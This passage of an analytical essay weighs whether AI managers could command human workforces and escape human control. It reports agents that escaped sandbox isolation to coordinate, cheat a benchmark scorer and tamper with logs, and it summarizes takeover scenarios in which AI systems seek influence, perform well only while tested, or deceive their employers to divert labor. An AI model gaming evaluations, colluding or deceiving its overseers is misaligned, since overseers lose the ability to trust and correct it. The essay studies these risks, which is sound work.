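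About 1,200 agents were running in separate sandboxes, closed computing environments meant to keep them apart. But they exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorized board, and 700 of them took part in the attack, according to a summary of METR's findings in noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents developed a universal cheat for ExploitGym within four hours, then worked together for days on ways to make the scorer accept cheats and tried to tamper with logs. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* had earlier reported OpenAI's account that the agents were seeking the benchmark's solutions, but the investigators concluded that they were trying to understand how the scorer worked.

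After the incident, it is unsafe to assume that separate environments will keep agents apart. But about 500 of the 1,200 agents did not join the attack. One of them called the activity malicious and declined to take part, according to a passage a reader quoted under the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*. Another reader objected that OpenAI had set very restrictive terms for the investigators' access. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. Another problem with the evidence is that 7% of the transcripts examined turned out to be spoofed.

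None of this shows that AI agents can manage people together, because the agents did not hire or supervise anyone. They belonged to one company and were working on the same benchmark at the same time, so they shared a reason to look for cheats. Software also lets an agent test an idea within minutes and try again. AI managers at rival employers would have different tasks and no obvious way to communicate, and a plan that needed human labor would have to continue for months in view of the people doing the work. The Decoder notes that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. That suggests misbehavior is not limited to one developer, but it doesn't show that agents from different developers work together.

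AI agents often cooperate badly. Mert Cemri and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley and the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo traced failures in teams of agents to poor specifications, poor coordination and poor checking of the finished work, according to *More Robust Multi-Agent Systems*. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, reports that the study identified 14 kinds of failure in 1,600 records of agents at work, across seven software frameworks. The study dates from 2025, so it is weaker evidence about the agents of 2026, and the Hugging Face attack suggests that coordination has improved. But an AI plan that used human labor would also need good specifications and checking.

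Copies of one model might also act alike without communicating. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that a single unusual case can make all the agents built on a model fail at once, and that their shared error can look like independent agreement. When Andon Labs replayed its hiring decision with seven different models, all of them recommended the same weak applicant. But a thousand shops making the same bad hire would not amount to a joint project. The shared tendency would have to push in a useful direction, for example if every copy bought slightly more computing equipment than its employer needed.

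A government could impose coordination by requiring every employer to use the same system. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, an interview with Tom Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, considers why authoritarian states might have an advantage in rapid industrial growth. A reader commenting on the interview objects to central direction on the grounds that even a very capable AI would need to find out what each person would accept in return for driving a taxi or digging a trench, which prices currently reveal. The problem is smaller if all the AI systems share one aim, because they can tell one another what they know, but human workers still have reasons not to disclose the lowest wage they would accept.

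Today the largest group of AIs that might plausibly act together is probably the copies of one developer's model. Counting only those copies would cut the total in the illustration from 360,000 worker-years to 108,000, which is still a great deal of labor.

### Would their authority carry over to new purposes?

An employer who lets an AI schedule warehouse shifts has not authorized it to build a laboratory. Job descriptions, budgets and customers all keep an AI manager from diverting more than a small share of a single company's labor, and most of these limits would remain if every company had an AI manager.

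However, some of the obstacles are people in other organizations, and AI may replace those people too. The *Glomar Explorer*'s suppliers wondered why a mining ship needed cryptographic equipment. If one AI system placed such an order, another accepted it and a third approved the payment, no human might read the order until the equipment arrived. The share of labor diverted therefore depends partly on how far AI management has spread. If AI systems acted together on both sides of most transactions, that share might rise from 0.1% to 1%, and the 360 million workers would supply 3.6 million worker-years.

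That figure depends on two demanding assumptions: that AI systems in different companies share an aim, and that each is willing to deceive the company it works for. Workers would still see what they were building, and a licensed engineer would still have to sign the plans. At $10 an hour, wages alone would cost $72 billion a year, or 1% of the payroll at every company involved. Owners might not notice 1% of payroll missing from one company's accounts, but the combined loss would be harder to hide from tax offices and economists who compare whole industries.

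Companies already build data centers and robots for customers. If the AI wanted these, the question would instead be whether owners could keep control of the finished product.

### Could people withdraw it in time?

The owners of a single company can cancel an AI system's contract and put someone else in charge. If most large companies had AI managers, this would be harder because there might be nobody to take over. Kulveit and colleagues describe what they call anticipatory disinvestment, in which people and firms stop building skills that they expect AI to make unnecessary. A logistics company that switched off its AI could then find few trained planners to hire.

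Technical choices can also become difficult to reverse. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) uses railways as an example. Britain settled its "gauge war" over track width by law in 1846, and such choices tend to last because so much else comes to depend on them. If a company's payroll, suppliers and customers all connected to it through AI managers, removing the managers would mean rebuilding those connections.

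But Jedlička mainly argues that people would resist. He criticizes *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar accounts for including feedback that makes disempowerment worse but omitting feedback that would slow it, such as strikes and political movements. His examples include the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. He adds that AI threatens skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organize than earlier workers were.

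The historical record gives only moderate support to this. The Luddites did not stop the power loom, and Jedlička acknowledges that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. But workers could limit the labor available to AI just by refusing to work, even if they couldn't stop AI from spreading. That threat is stronger against a manager that depends on human staff than against one with robots. Jedlička also expects countries to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, so a manager with wide powers in one country might have few in another.

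He also writes that employees of AI companies, their suppliers and others whose income depends on AI could form an "AI-loyalist" bloc that would take the other side. An attempt to withdraw authority from AI managers could therefore turn into a conflict among people.

People also need a warning before they withdraw. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), an influential essay on how AI might escape human control, points out that society might not act until a clear failure showed the danger. If people corrected every small failure promptly, there might never be a medium-sized one to alarm them. The attack on Hugging Face was a public warning about coordination among agents, but there has been no comparable warning about AI managers of human staff.

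### Losing influence without a hidden plan

AI could also end human control without any secret project that needed labor. Christiano's essay, *Gradual Disempowerment* and Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) are about this possibility.

Christiano begins with the fact that some goals are easier to measure than others. For example, reducing reported crimes is easier than preventing crime. In his scenario, AI systems that learn by trial and error become very good at pursuing measurable goals, and the gap between those goals and what people want grows. Investors still own shares in profitable companies, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking their decisions matter.

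In the second part of the essay, some AI systems come to seek influence for themselves. Training may fail to remove them, because a system that seeks influence has good reason to perform well while people are testing it. At first such systems gain influence by being useful. Eventually a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack sets off failures across many automated systems at once, and people cannot recover. Christiano also describes a quieter ending, in which military leaders issue an order and nobody carries it out.

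In a story by Critch, companies buy software that recommends better business decisions, and managers discover that it can direct their staff for them. Firms that don't adopt it fall behind. The most automated companies begin to trade mainly with one another in a "production web", and within a few years they replace nearly all their human workers with software and robots. Their directors can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them content. In one version, governments can't shut the companies down without fighting both the companies and the people who depend on them.

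In another version of Critch's story, engineering is automated before management, and in a third, the banks adapt instead of being bypassed. The outcome is the same because competition still rewards whichever company produces faster, so correcting or shutting down one AI system would not be enough to prevent it.

Competition would not obviously lead to this outcome. A company whose AI did what the shareholders wanted could automate just as fully and trade just as quickly, and its profits would still go to people. Critch's answer is that the software's real objectives are hidden in a large network of numbers that developers tuned to produce profitable decisions, so nobody can confirm that those objectives match what the shareholders want. The story is less convincing if developers can solve that problem before companies hand over control.

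In the most general account, Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people tolerably well partly because they need people. In the United States, about 60% of economic output pays for labor, and consumer spending is about 70% of output. Workers can strike, and consumers can take their money elsewhere. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink and people would lose both kinds of influence. Governments funded by taxes from AI companies would also have less reason to listen to their citizens. This could happen even if AI systems didn't seek power together.

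These accounts are often cited alongside the claim that AI managers could command a huge workforce, but they describe a different process. In Critch's story, the period of AI managers and human staff lasts only a few years. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, people lose influence because AI replaces their labor rather than directing it. As long as AI managers need human workers, those workers have leverage because they can refuse to cooperate. Once AI no longer needs them, labor stops being a limit and they lose that leverage.

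### The tenfold estimate

AI direction could also reduce the number of workers a project needs. Davidson and Hadshar multiply three factors to get 12, then round down to reach their tenfold estimate.

| Source of the increase | Factor | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better individual performance | 2 | Differences between workers in the same job | Assumes AI advice can turn an average worker into one of the best |
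| Better-run organizations | 3 | Differences between firms | Firms also differ in equipment and staff |
| More manual workers | 2 | The authors' judgment | Manual workers already outnumber office workers worldwide |

For individual performance, they use two studies in which workers three standard deviations above the mean produced about 1.6 and 1.9 times as much as the average worker. In a normal distribution, about one worker in 740 is that good. For organizations, they use three papers in which a firm two standard deviations above the mean is between 1.7 and 3.7 times as productive as the average firm. They chose two standard deviations for firms, rather than three, because AI could quickly improve a firm's planning but not its machinery.

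Multiplying the low figures gives 2.7 and multiplying the high ones gives 7, before anyone changes jobs. If the number of manual workers also doubled, the high figure would be 14. The evidence therefore supports a range from about 3 to 14, and ten is toward the upper end. Even the low figure may include some of the gain twice, since productive firms probably have better workers.

Readers of the note disagreed about whether to assume that workers' productivity follows a normal distribution. Critics said this assumption settles the answer in advance, because almost nobody in a normal distribution is ten times as productive as the average. If a few workers are far better than everyone else, bringing others up to their level would raise output much more. Defenders replied that studies of most jobs do find a roughly normal distribution, and that very wide gaps appear mainly in elite knowledge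 work. Davidson and Hadshar mention a study that measured performance in dollars and found workers three standard deviations above the mean to be 25 times as productive as the median. But dollar figures partly reflect a worker's position. A technician who prevents a breakdown on a factory's most expensive machine may save millions, but if there is only one such machine, a hundred equally good technicians would not save a hundred times as much.

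No experiment described here has tested whether AI direction produces gains of this size, and the two authors present their figure only as a rough estimate. Luna was lenient about lateness, which is far from raising staff to the standard of the best shop assistants.

If a sixfold gain were possible, the 360,000 diverted worker-years would accomplish as much as 2.2 million do today. But everyone else could use the same methods, including competitors and governments that wanted to stop the AI. The phones the AI used to watch and listen to workers could also record any unusual task, though this would help the owners only if someone other than the AI examined the recordings. Because people can only work so efficiently, the gain would happen only once, and AI management would raise the labor limit without removing it.

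### Materials, machines, permits and time

An AI with a large workforce would soon run into limits other than labor. Suppose it had 360,000 full-time workers and a construction project that needed 30,000 worker-years. The workers could supply that much labor in a month, but the project would take longer. Concrete has to harden, and suppliers of specialized machines often have long backlogs. Only one company in the world makes the most advanced machines for printing computer chips. A planning office may take a year to approve the site, or may refuse.

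Faster workers would help less than the sixfold figure suggests. If a project takes 100 weeks, of which 40 depend on how fast people work and 60 on deliveries, permits and hardening concrete, workers who are six times as fast would finish it in about 67 weeks. They would also use materials six times as fast while working, so shortages could delay them further.

Binder's model of an automated economy shows how long some of these limits could last. He assumes that AI can already do all human cognitive work and that investors put enormous sums into robots and factories. Even then, electricity generation would take about four years to double, because the industry is already large and expensive to expand. Machinery prices would rise at first as investors bid against one another, and factories might need more human workers for a while. He does not expect minerals to be a serious obstacle, since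 mining is only about 1% of output. He also thinks regulation would slow the process without stopping it, because some country would always allow it, but this is a political forecast, not a result of the model.

| Limit | If AI managers directed much of the workforce |
|---|---|
| Finding and hiring people | Mostly disappears |
| Cost of explaining, checking and paying for each task | Falls sharply |
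| Hiding that an AI is in charge | Disappears, because staff expect it |
| Hiding what the work is for | Remains, but weakens if AI systems also run suppliers and customers |
| Acting together across companies | Becomes a new limit, which a single employer did not face |
| Keeping the authority to give orders | Remains, but owners may find it harder to replace the AI |
| Materials, machines, permits and time | Remain, and are more likely to cause the delay |
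| Workers' ability to refuse | Remains until robots can replace them |

Robots could remove the need for workers long before they could do every job. Binder calculates that if people still had to perform one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because workers from the other 19 could move to it. He estimates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a person paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. An AI that could obtain enough of these robots would no longer need to manage a human workforce, openly or in secret.
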